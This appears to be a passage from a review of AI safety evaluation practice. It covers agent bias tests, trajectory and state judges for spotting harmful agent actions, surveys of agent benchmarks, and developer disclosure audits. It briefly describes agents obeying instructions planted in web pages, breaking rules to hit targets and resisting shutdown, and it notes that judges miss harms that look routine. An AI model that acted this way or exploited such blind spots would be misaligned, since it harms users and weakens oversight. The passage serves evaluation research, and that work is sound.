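There is less evidence on whether agents treat people unequally. In Gringras's bias items, a model answers a question about people in a short passage, and it can do that without stereotyping and still make unequal decisions. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested decisions in *AgentFairBench*. They wrote fictional profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, and made six versions of each, with names chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Everything else in the profile stayed the same, as in the matched dialect requests described earlier.

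Across 7,909 decisions by four models, Morla and colleagues found a small, consistent difference in four of the hiring comparisons. Names suggesting white men got the lowest scores in all four, the reverse of what such audits usually find. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations, measured against the random variation in a model's scores when it repeated the same decision. Three of the four models came from one company, and the researchers don't present the result as a finding about agents in general.

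Their correction to the statistics may be more useful to a product team. Suppose the shop scores the same request in six dialects and takes the gap between the highest and lowest scores. It then compares that gap with the difference between two repeated runs of one version, to see whether the gap exceeds ordinary noise. The comparison is unfair because the highest and lowest of six numbers will usually be further apart than two numbers are. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation $\sigma$ and dialect has no effect, the expected gaps are

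$$E[R_6] \approx 2.53\,\sigma, \qquad E[R_2] \approx 1.13\,\sigma,$$

so the first will be about 2.25 times the second even for a perfectly fair assistant. An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* found a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity. The remedy is to compare the six-way gap with the gap expected from six noisy runs.

*AgentFairBench* is also less of an agent test than its name suggests. Each decision was a single call to a model, and the conditions with more "agency" only added an instruction, such as to reason step by step or to imagine a panel discussion. In one condition the model could ask for more information, but no tool ran and the model received nothing. The test therefore couldn't have shown discrimination that arises while an agent works, for instance when it searches harder for a reason to refuse some customers.

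Simple tests of bias may not carry over to realistic settings. Morla and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. Audits also tend to cover only a few kinds of decision. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and it samples everyday activities instead. Handling a late refund on a pair of shoes would count as an everyday activity. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that an agent could perform worse on unrelated tasks when a developer gave it a demographic persona, but it didn't test how agents treat different users.

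### Graders that read the record and graders that inspect the result

Even when a test provokes a harmful action, the grader has to notice it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared LLM judges that had different evidence about the same runs. One judge read the trajectory, including the agent's final message. Another never saw the trajectory but could inspect the final state with read-only tools. A third had both the trajectory and the tools. All three used the same model and the same list of harms.

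The runs came from three environments. In two, both from the DecodingTrust-Arena platform, agents worked through a command line or a web browser, and the researchers confirmed harm by separately inspecting the files or stored data. The third was OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues that covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and the model's own misbehavior. It has 150 human-labeled runs of agents operating a computer. OS-Harm's original judge, which mainly reads the trajectory, had flagged 39 of the 61 harmful runs and 2 of the 89 harmless ones.

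The table counts the confirmed harms that Setia and colleagues' first two judges caught, in runs where both gave a verdict.

| Environment | Harms | Trajectory judge | State judge | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 |
| Total | 127 | 76 | 99 | 109 |

In the first two environments combined, the trajectory judge found 53% of the harms, and the two judges together found 94%. On OS-Harm, the figures were 67% and 77%. Of all 127 harms, both judges found 66, only the state judge found 33, only the trajectory judge found 10, and both missed 18.

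The browser was hardest for the trajectory judge, probably because clicks, unlike typed commands, don't show what they do. In other cases the record was complete but looked routine. When the judge missed a harm in the first two environments, its stated reasons usually described the action as authorized, requested or normal.

The trajectory judge was better at catching harms that left the environment unchanged. In eight of the ten cases that it alone caught, the harm was that the agent complied with an instruction, which left no trace in the files. The state judge also had trouble with at least one deletion, because it was given only the final state and couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed.

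These comparisons depend on how the researchers determined whether harm occurred. In the first two environments, they confirmed harm by inspecting the environment, which favors a judge that does the same. OS-Harm's annotators labeled runs from the trajectory, which favors the trajectory judge. The 53% and the 67% therefore shouldn't be treated as estimates of the same general rate. It is safer to conclude that each judge caught harms the other missed in both the command-line and OS-Harm runs.

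On OS-Harm, adding the state judge caught six more harms but also raised nine more false alarms. On the 86 harmless runs, the trajectory judge raised 6 false alarms, the state judge 14, and the two together 15. Some of the state judge's extra alarms might have been real harms that the annotators couldn't see, but Setia and colleagues regard the false alarms as a problem for their method to solve.

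False alarms matter more when harm is rare. Suppose the shop grades 1,000 runs of its assistant, of which 10 are harmful, and the OS-Harm rates apply. The trajectory judge would catch about 7 of the harmful runs and wrongly flag about 69 others. The two judges together would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 173. A team might accept that many false alarms once, before a release, but not after every change. Setia and colleagues similarly recommend running the state judge once over a broad set of tasks, then turning what it finds into automatic checks that need few resources to run.

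A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of harms on OS-Harm, compared with 77% for two separate judges. It also investigated much less, averaging 12.6 tool calls per run against the state judge's 24.1. It seems to have stopped checking once it had an account of what happened. The differences in harms caught were small, only one or two runs in the command-line and browser environments, but the drop in tool calls was large and consistent.

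All these samples are small. The browser figures rest on only 22 harms. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, so its score of 21 out of 22 overstates how much it would catch in practice. The researchers tested only one agent model in each environment and didn't repeat the judgments to see whether they were stable.

The trajectory judge's results still probably overstate how many harms a standard agent suite would catch. That judge was given a list of harms and told to look for them, while the judge in a metric such as DeepEval's task completion is not.

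Fixed checks of the final state can miss a harm that takes an unexpected form. DecodingTrust-Arena's designers wrote its checks before any agent ran. On four tasks that let the agent choose its method, these checks caught one of the four harms, while both judges with access to the final state caught all four.

Setia and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to a check that compares the whole environment before and after a run. The shop's comparison of two copies of its database is such a check, and it would avoid the state judge's problem with missing files. But it covers only the database, so it would not detect a made-up complaint that the assistant emailed to the courier's employer.

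## Surveys of benchmarks: which harms researchers test in which systems

The experiments on retrieval systems and agents each covered only a few systems and harms. Surveys of benchmarks cover more. A benchmark is a published set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Product tests often start from research of this kind, as Ragas' retrieval metrics did. If researchers divide harms by type of system as the testing frameworks do, a developer who turns to research for a metric the framework lacks will find the same gaps.

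Research shows much the same division. Benchmarks for discrimination and harmful text mostly test models that only write, while benchmarks for agents mostly test attacks, tool errors and loss of control. But part of the division comes from how researchers chose what to survey, so a harm missing from a survey may still have a benchmark.

### Forty benchmarks for agents

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) collected 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 that test whether agents behave safely. They coded each against ten categories of risk. A benchmark could have more than one main target, so the category counts add up to 49.

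| Risk | Example | Benchmarks with this as a main target |
|---|---|---|
| Direct misuse | Carrying out a fraud that the user requests | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | Sending money to the wrong account | 5 |
| Goal misalignment | Breaking a rule to meet a performance target | 4 |
| Multi-agent risks | Several agents colluding on prices | 9 |
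| Memory and state | Acting on false records planted in memory | 7 |
| Environment | A household robot creating a physical hazard | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | Resisting shutdown | 6 |
| Privacy | Sending private data to an outsider | 6 |
| Robustness | Behaving differently when someone rewords a request | 0 |

None of the ten categories covers discrimination, self-harm or emotional dependence on a chatbot. Li and colleagues put sycophancy under goal misalignment, but they mean an agent that carries out a harmful request to please its user. A support assistant that feeds a customer's obsession with a courier by agreeing with him doesn't fit that description well. Some benchmarks may include cases of these harms under other headings (AgentHarm alone covers 11 types of harmful request), but a reader couldn't tell from the categories.

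The survey's scope explains part of the absence. Li and colleagues excluded general tests of text, such as ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts for toxic language and BBQ for social bias. That is reasonable in a survey of agents, because those tests give the model nothing to act with. But the search terms combined words for agents with "safety", "security", "risk" or "alignment", and did not include "fairness" or "bias". The search may therefore also have missed benchmarks for unequal decisions by agents if they were described only as fairness tests.

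Small differences between the counts don't mean much. One author assigned the codes, and three language models then flagged doubtful ones for another look, but no second person coded independently.

Li and colleagues also warn that the counts overstate how thoroughly researchers test each risk. Tool misuse, for example, the category closest to an assistant canceling the wrong order, has five benchmarks. According to the survey's coding, three of them depend on a harmful request or on hostile content in the agent's surroundings. The other two, ToolEmu and OpenAgentSafety, mainly test for harm without an adversary, as when an agent mishandles a customer's honest request.

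Other categories are also narrow. All six privacy benchmarks test privacy together with something else, such as prompt injection or negotiation between agents. The three environment benchmarks concern robots in simulated homes, so they would not cover a courier who loses work because an agent filed a false complaint. The memory category includes several tests of retrieval systems, but in all of them an attacker plants text in the document store. None combines a harmful question with harmless documents, a combination that made most models less safe in the experiment by An and colleagues.

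The methods are also similar. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in simplified test environments and 26 give the agent a fixed set of tools. Twenty-four measure safety but not whether the agent does its job, so their scores don't distinguish caution from inactivity.

Li and colleagues argue that simplified environments make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks where a safety problem could arise, even with harmless prompts. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This comparison is at most weak evidence for the claim, because the benchmarks used different tasks and models, and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent only.

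### Text benchmarks and the 83% figure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks of all kinds, using search terms that included fairness, bias and privacy. They didn't sort the benchmarks by type of system, but the division is fairly clear from their published list. Dozens of entries test for social bias or toxic language in text. Only a few test agents, and even fewer test retrieval systems, as RAGTruth does.

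In the survey, 170 of the benchmarks test known risks with test cases fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a known risk, five bring in problems documented in other fields, and two look for unforeseen behavior. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model gets a single message and gives a single answer, so those tests can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. Only 34% explicitly state which risks they cover. A product team that uses one of the others has to work out for itself what the benchmark leaves out.

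These percentages come from a sample of 210 benchmarks. The reviewers stopped there because further batches no longer showed new patterns, and they call their exact counts indicative.

Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe mental-health problems, including self-harm. It includes conversations of several turns and problems that the teenager reveals only gradually. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This estimate is rough and depends on assumptions about usage, but it shows how two models with the same benchmark score could cause different amounts of harm. The benchmark measures the quality of single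 responses and conversations, not whether a teenager comes to depend on the chatbot.

There is also some evidence about what researchers measure when they evaluate agents, with or without a safety benchmark. Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues (2025) reviewed 84 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 in *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims*. They found technical measures, such as accuracy and speed, in 83% of the papers, safety measures in 53%, and human-centered measures, such as trust and ease of use, in 30%.

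The 83% of papers with technical measures includes the 15% that also had human-centered measures, because a paper could count under several headings. The share with technical measures and no human-centered ones is therefore 83 − 15 = 68%.

Even that figure is approximate, because the published percentages are inconsistent. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry papers. Both are above the overall 83%, which would be impossible if the two groups together made up the 84 papers.

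The 53% figure for safety probably overstates the share of papers that tested for harm. A paper qualified if it measured failure rates or unusual cases, so a study of how often an agent failed to finish its task could count. Only 5% of the papers measured anything over a longer period, which is when a slowly growing harm would appear.

### Whether benchmarks agree about which models are safe

A developer who finds a benchmark for the right harm still needs to know whether another benchmark would give different results. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks to see whether the models ranked similarly on each. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target.

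They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models, each model's ranks add up to a total. If the rankings agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. Let $S$ be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Without ties,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal. Unrelated rankings give an average of $1/m$, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. Li and colleagues report $W = 0.10$ with $p = 0.94$, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a value at least this high 94% of the time. The check therefore found no sign of agreement.

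Finding no sign of agreement among the benchmarks doesn't show that they disagree. The calculation used eleven models because Llama 4 Maverick couldn't complete AgentHarm. With eleven models and four rankings, the average correlation between pairs of rankings would have to reach about 0.28 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, so weaker agreement could easily go undetected.

One of the four rankings, InjecAgent, also contained almost no information, because ten of the eleven models scored zero and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50. Applying the standard correction for ties to the published scores gives a $W$ of about 0.19 instead of 0.10, with $p$ around 0.67. The corrected $W$ is also below 0.25, so the conclusion doesn't change, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

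The rankings could also differ because the benchmarks measure different risks. A model can be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at noticing planted instructions. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the only two that test the same risk, and their results are hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the planted instructions in every AgentDojo case and in none of the InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo scores to very capable agents following all instructions, including planted ones, but this doesn't explain why the same models ignored the ones in InjecAgent. The scoring needs checking before anyone relies on this contrast.

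Li and colleagues did publish confidence intervals. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review by Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, made a more controlled comparison of five text benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, had thirteen open models answer all the prompts, and applied every scorer to the same answers.

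A model's unsafe rate tended to vary more when the scorer changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099), though the difference was only borderline significant. In the clearest example, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four scorers marked between 12% and 45% of them as unsafe.

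The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks whatever the combination. The models in the middle changed rank, and the three that moved most had all had extra training for a specialist field. One finance model's rank varied across nine places out of 13. The choice of benchmark may therefore matter most for companies that adapt a model to their own business.

For each harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell also calculated how similarly different benchmarks ranked the models. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranked the models on that harm and on its other harms. If privacy scores measure privacy, then privacy scores from two different benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a privacy score and a malware score from the same benchmark.

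| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

For the last three harms, a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the harm. The researchers matched categories by label, so part of the disagreement may come from the same label meaning different things in different benchmarks.

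The privacy prompts also test for a different problem from the shop's. In one recurring type, the user asks how to get someone's personal details by telephone. A model that refuses to help with that might still send Ms. Lind's address to another customer, because nobody in that conversation has asked for anything improper. A team that picked a benchmark by its heading could believe it had tested for privacy leaks when it hadn't.

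### A harm that is not on the list

Most of these benchmarks start from an existing list of harms. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a search within a fixed list can't reveal that the list is incomplete. Gaikwad is responding to studies in which automated red teaming finds more weaknesses than people do, at lower cost. An automated attacker can try thousands of wordings for each listed harm, but this process doesn't prompt it to suggest new harms.

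Gaikwad's main precedent comes from cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and traced almost all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and weak human procedures, which better attacks on the mathematics wouldn't have found.

Gaikwad put 75 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviors, to Llama-3.1-8B in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English requests produced an unsafe answer. In each of the other languages, five to eight did, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3%). If the true rate of unsafe answers were the same in English as in the translations, a result this uneven would have a probability of 0.0013.

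That calculation treats the 375 translated requests as independent, although they are five versions of the same 75. The difference doesn't depend on pooling them, since even the smallest single-language result, five against none, would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The more serious limits are that Gaikwad tested one small model and used a small classifier to label the answers, with no native speaker checking them.

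The experiment supports a slightly different claim from the argument, because all the harms in it were already on HarmBench's list and the English tests failed to provoke them. A team could find these untriggered harms by translating test cases it already has. They matter in practice because most safety benchmarks are in English only, as the catalogue *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) shows. But they aren't evidence that a whole kind of harm was missing.

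The argument holds for any search that varies the wording of listed harms and scores the results against the same list, but not for all automated testing. One of the two benchmarks that Yu and colleagues classed as looking for unforeseen behavior used language models to write the tests, and it found failures its designers hadn't specified. Gaikwad says it would count against the claim if, for example, an automated attacker with an English-centered list found local harms as often as local evaluators do. Until someone runs that comparison, asking people who know the setting is a sensible precaution. One of the shop's staff who speaks the regional dialect might think to test whether the dialect affects refund decisions, a test that an optimizer working through a list of toxic phrases would not produce.

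### No benchmark, or a benchmark that few people use

Readers of these surveys could conclude that a harm has no benchmark when one exists outside the surveys' scope. The table compares the surveys' findings with the benchmarks described in earlier sections.

| Harm | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| An agent forgets a safety instruction when it summarizes earlier messages to save space | Li and colleagues' survey found none up to March 2026 |
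| An agent behaves inconsistently when someone rewords a request | None as a main target, but seven cover robustness in part |
| An agent makes unequal decisions about people | No category in the agent survey, but *AgentFairBench* tests single decisions |
| A retrieval system gives dangerous answers based on its documents | None in the agent survey, but *RAG-Safety-Bench* tests this |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Outside the agent survey's scope, and not a separate category in the review of 210 |

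Only the first row supports the conclusion that no benchmark existed as of the search date. A team testing for unequal decisions or dangerous answers from documents can start from published test cases, but a team testing for a forgotten safety instruction has to write both the cases and the scoring rule. The surveys don't establish whether a benchmark for emotional dependence exists, because neither looked for one specifically.

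Counting published benchmarks doesn't show how often developers use them. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues recorded which benchmarks researchers had published, but not how many product teams run them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* offers slightly more relevant evidence. It reports that the best-known benchmarks cluster around familiar risks, while newer or more specialized ones cover several risks that matter in deployed products. It is therefore plausible that developers use the specialized tests less, but product teams may not run a benchmark that researchers know well, and they may run one that few researchers know.

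## Interviews and audits: what developers test and disclose

In interviews and surveys, developers report what they test, and an audit of 30 commercial agents covers what their makers publish. Many teams seem to choose their tests without following a recommended set, so incomplete documentation can explain only some of the harms they miss.

### How nineteen practitioners chose their tests

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews that van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues held between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build products on language models. They recruited the interviewees through professional networks, social media and industry conferences. The interviewees' organizations ranged from fewer than five people to more than 500, and most used another company's model instead of training their own.

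Six interviewees worked on products that find documents or use them to answer questions, including a legal research tool. Four worked on conversational products, such as voice assistants for cars. The rest worked on summarizing, generating or classifying text, or on evaluation and governance. None of these tasks centers on acting through tools, so the interviews are better evidence about retrieval systems and chatbots than about agents.

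Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the product's field, and 13 used some kind of automated test. Twelve described "vibe checks", in which a developer or designer tries the product and judges the output by feel. Only three were using LLM judges, which most of the ready-made metrics depend on. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on the finished product.

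When interviewees did choose a metric, they mainly wanted one they could act on and explain. One picked the F1 score because it gave colleagues a single number. Another kept only measures the team could improve. These preferences lead to short lists of metrics like those vendors recommend, but the interviewees had their own reasons for them.

At a company that makes case-management software, designers, product managers and engineers found in a meeting about evaluation that they had all been discussing different things. They settled on groundedness, or whether an answer is based on the customer's documents, because it was the option they objected to least. Vendors also recommend groundedness for retrieval systems, which may have influenced the choice, or the idea may just be easy to understand. A metric for unfair refusals would probably be harder to settle on, because people would first have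 to agree on what counts as unfair.

Even after choosing groundedness, the company hadn't settled what to do with the scores. When the interviewee asked whether it would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered. Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had trouble turning results into improvements, often because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. This is the "results-actionability gap" in the paper's title, and it means a harm can remain even after a team has measured it. One data scientist said colleagues had released a product with known problems because the findings arrived too late.

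Informal testing can find harms that no standard metric covers. One team asked a young Black woman to try its chatbot, and she found it patronizing. The developers hadn't noticed this, and even after her feedback they didn't know which part of the system to change.

But this kind of testing works best for problems that a person can see in a reply. Someone trying out the shop's support assistant would notice an insult, but probably not a deleted order record if the reply was a polite confirmation. A handful of trial requests would also be too few to reveal unequal refunds. Another difficulty interviewees described was testing only the "happy path", where everything goes as planned and many harms are never triggered.

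The interviews record only what people say they do. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment may have favored people already interested in evaluation, in which case testing is probably less thorough elsewhere. The interviews are also more than a year and a half old, and the use of LLM judges may have grown since then.

### Larger surveys of teams with agents in use

Three larger surveys cover some of what the interviews leave out, including agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) collected 306 survey responses, concentrated on the 86 about agents in use or in a pilot, and also interviewed 20 teams. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports 1,340 responses from November and December 2025. LangChain sells tools for tracing and testing agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology. In December 2025 and January 2026,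 *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies connected to a start-up accelerator.

| Survey | How teams test | Closest figure on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 74% have people check outputs, 52% use LLM judges, 42% use fixed rules (31 answers) | 3% rank transparency and governance, which includes bias, as their top challenge (29 answers) |
| LangChain | 52% run tests on prepared cases, 37% score live use, and 23% of those with agents in production do no evaluation | 25% of respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees name security as a barrier |
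| Lu and colleagues | 26% have no explicit criteria, 33% inspect a few examples by hand, 11% have structured test data and automated tests | 15% name safety or compliance risks as a technical challenge |

The middle column lists testing methods, which don't show what harms a team tests for. A team that uses an LLM judge may be checking for privacy leaks or only for a friendly tone. The last column lists concerns, which are also a poor guide to testing. Of Lu and colleagues' 27 companies, sixteen named inconsistent output, eleven named factual errors, and only four named safety or compliance. The 23 that didn't mention safety or compliance may have solved the problem, never looked for it, or found other problems more pressing.

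Pan and colleagues' percentages come from few answers, because every question was optional. The 3% for transparency and governance represents one respondent out of 29. That category covers discriminatory outcomes, so discrimination was part of the top challenge for only one team. Pan and colleagues caution that a low rank doesn't mean a team considers the problem unimportant.

Privacy is a more immediate issue for these teams, since 69% of the systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. In the interviews, teams said they protected privacy through contracts that bar the model's provider from training on their users' data. Such a contract wouldn't stop the support assistant from giving Ms. Lind's address to another customer.

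Some teams may have less need for certain tests because they have limited what their agents can do. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access to data, and three kept them in isolated or simulated environments. One such agent investigates faults in computer systems and proposes fixes for an engineer to carry out. Leaving out a test for deletions is reasonable for a read-only agent because it can't delete an order, but the agent can still reveal an address or give an engineer bad advice. The shop's assistant can't be read-only if it issues refunds, though the shop could require a person to approve each one.

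LangChain's figures also suggest that many teams already have the data they need to detect harmful actions. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way of monitoring them, and 71.5% could trace individual steps and tool calls. Teams with tracing still have to write tests that check these tool calls, because a metric that reads only the reply doesn't cover them.

### Whether documentation shapes what teams test

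Interviewees more often described judging by feel, asking experts and inventing their own criteria than looking up a product type and adopting its metrics. One complained that the available frameworks were academic and untested in real products, so the team built its own. These findings weaken the claim that the metrics vendors recommend for each product type determine what developers measure.

Similar evidence comes from Microsoft, which publishes recommended combinations of metrics. Van der Maden and colleagues cite Nahar and colleagues' study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. The study may predate the current recommendations, but it shows that teams at a company with extensive testing expertise don't necessarily follow a standard set.

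Documentation could still matter indirectly. In the two surveys that asked about LLM judges, about half of the respondents use them, and a team that takes its judges from a library is likely to start with the ones it offers. Teams also pick up terms from vendors, as the case-management company may have done with "groundedness", and a team that has never heard of a metric for prohibited actions is less likely to suggest one.

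Lack of time and of anyone responsible for testing seems to better explain why some teams ignore the recommendations. In 19 of the 27 companies Lu and colleagues studied, developers did the testing as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three relied entirely on user feedback after release. A developer with an afternoon to check a new version will probably check whether it works. Finding an unfair difference in refunds would require writing hundreds of matched requests, and somebody would have to decide that this was worth the time.

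The two explanations call for different remedies. If documentation is the main cause, adding a privacy metric to every recommended set should lead more teams to test for leaks. If the main causes are a lack of time and no one being responsible for testing, teams wouldn't use the new metric until their company gave someone the job. A survey could help distinguish the two explanations by asking teams with similar products which category they chose, whether they followed published advice, and which harms they tested for. If teams that called their product an agent tested for different harms than teams that called it a chatbot, the category probably affects what teams test. If both groups lacked the same tests, a lack of time or responsibility would be the more likely cause.

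The case that product categories cause gaps is stronger for teams that adopt a vendor's set than for teams in general. The number of teams in each group is unknown.

### Thirty agents and what their makers publish

Audits avoid some of the problems of self-reporting, because anyone can check a published document. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what was publicly known about 30 agents at the end of 2025. They divided the agents by how people use them:

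- 12 chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code
- 5 agents that operate a browser, computer or phone, such as Perplexity's Comet
- 13 enterprise products for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio

All 30 systems in the audit can act through tools, which makes them agents in the sense used here, so the audit provides no comparison with retrieval systems or ordinary chatbots. It also leaves out agents built for a single field, so it would exclude the shop's assistant but could include a platform on which the shop might build it.

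For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and at least one other checked each entry. "None found" meant they had found no public information, while "None" meant they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They recorded evidence about the agent itself, so a safety test of the underlying model alone generally didn't count.

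The developers could correct the draft entries from December 12, 2025 to January 11, 2026. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The holidays may have kept some from replying.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives slightly different percentages.

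| Group | Safety entries with no information | Share in the paper | Share in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% | 43% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% | 64% |
| Enterprise | 69 of 104 | 66% | 63% |

Chat products have the fewest gaps in both versions, but the order of the other two groups changes. The university must have counted differently for its announcement, because 64% can't be a share of 40 entries (25 would be 62.5% and 26 would be 65%). There are only five browser agents, so the difference between browser and enterprise products isn't reliable in either version.

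The better result for chat products may have more to do with who makes them. Staufer and colleagues found the fullest safety reporting at large AI companies, several of which sell chat products. Within the chat group, Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while Manus had information in only one.

Enterprise products also raise the question of who is responsible for safety. Their makers often leave protections to the customer and tend to define safety as data security and compliance with standards. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets a business build its own agents, but HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. By default, a person has to approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. If the shop built its assistant on such a platform, the shop and the platform's maker might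 each assume that the other had tested how the assistant handles refunds.

Only three of the eight fields directly concern tests for harm, so the 135 empty entries don't represent 135 missing tests. The fields are protections, containment, types of risk evaluated, internal safety results, outside testing, performance benchmarks, schemes for reporting vulnerabilities, and known incidents. An empty entry for incidents may even be a good sign. The results for individual fields are more useful. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information on outside testing.

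Disclosure was also limited among the agents that need the least supervision. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

### What the published evaluations cover

These evaluations appear in system cards, documents in which a developer describes a system's risks and safety test results. Staufer and colleagues summarize the evaluations of two of the four agents, and the two are quite different.

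The tests listed for ChatGPT Agent cover compliance with OpenAI's usage policies, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), hallucinations, fairness, cyber capabilities, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three of the seven kinds of harm discussed earlier are easy to find in this list. The policy compliance and jailbreak tests relate to harmful text, the hallucination tests to false information, and the fairness tests to discrimination.

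The summary has no separate heading for privacy leaks, harm that builds up over a conversation, accidental destructive actions or harm to people who aren't users. The card could cover some of these under broader headings, since a usage policy might, for example, forbid revealing private data. A heading can also be broader than the tests under it. A fairness test might cover stereotyping in text but not unequal decisions.

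The entry for Claude Code refers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models it can run on. That card has a section on agentic misuse and results from an outside red-teaming benchmark for tool use. Neither is described as a test of mistakes made during an honest request, such as deleting the wrong file. To protect against such mistakes, Claude Code can only read files by default and asks for permission before editing them or running commands. Users can turn on automatic approval, and testing the agent in that mode would show how much the permission step helps prevent mistakes.

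Claude Code's perfect score on the safety fields therefore needs some interpretation. Half of the eight entries refer to the same card for the underlying model. The researchers are also not fully consistent about whether such a card counts. In most places they say that four agents have their own system cards, but in their case study of ChatGPT Agent they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use do. On the stricter count, two rather than four of the 13 most autonomous agents had a dedicated safety document.

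### Why silence doesn't show that a company ran no tests

A company may test a product but keep the results private because they reveal weaknesses, because a contract forbids publication, or because nobody asked for them. For example, an outside firm carried out penetration testing on HubSpot's Breeze, trying to break into the system to find its weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

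How much silence reveals depends on how often companies that run tests publish them. Let $p$ be the share of developers that test their agent for safety, and $d$ the share of those that publish something about it. Among the developers that publish nothing, the share that did run tests is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

A lack of published results is strong evidence that a developer ran no tests only where developers that test normally publish. Suppose 80% of developers test their agents. If only 20% of those publish their results, about 76% of the developers that publish nothing have run tests. If 90% publish, the figure falls to about 29%.

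Publishing test results doesn't seem to have been normal for these agents. Only nine of the 30 had published results on capability benchmarks, even though companies have a commercial reason to advertise them. The other 21 were very likely also tested to see whether they worked. At most five agents had published internal safety results, so the difference between capability and safety reporting is modest. Staufer said in the university's announcement that developers are much more open about capabilities than about safety, but that may be true only of product descriptions.

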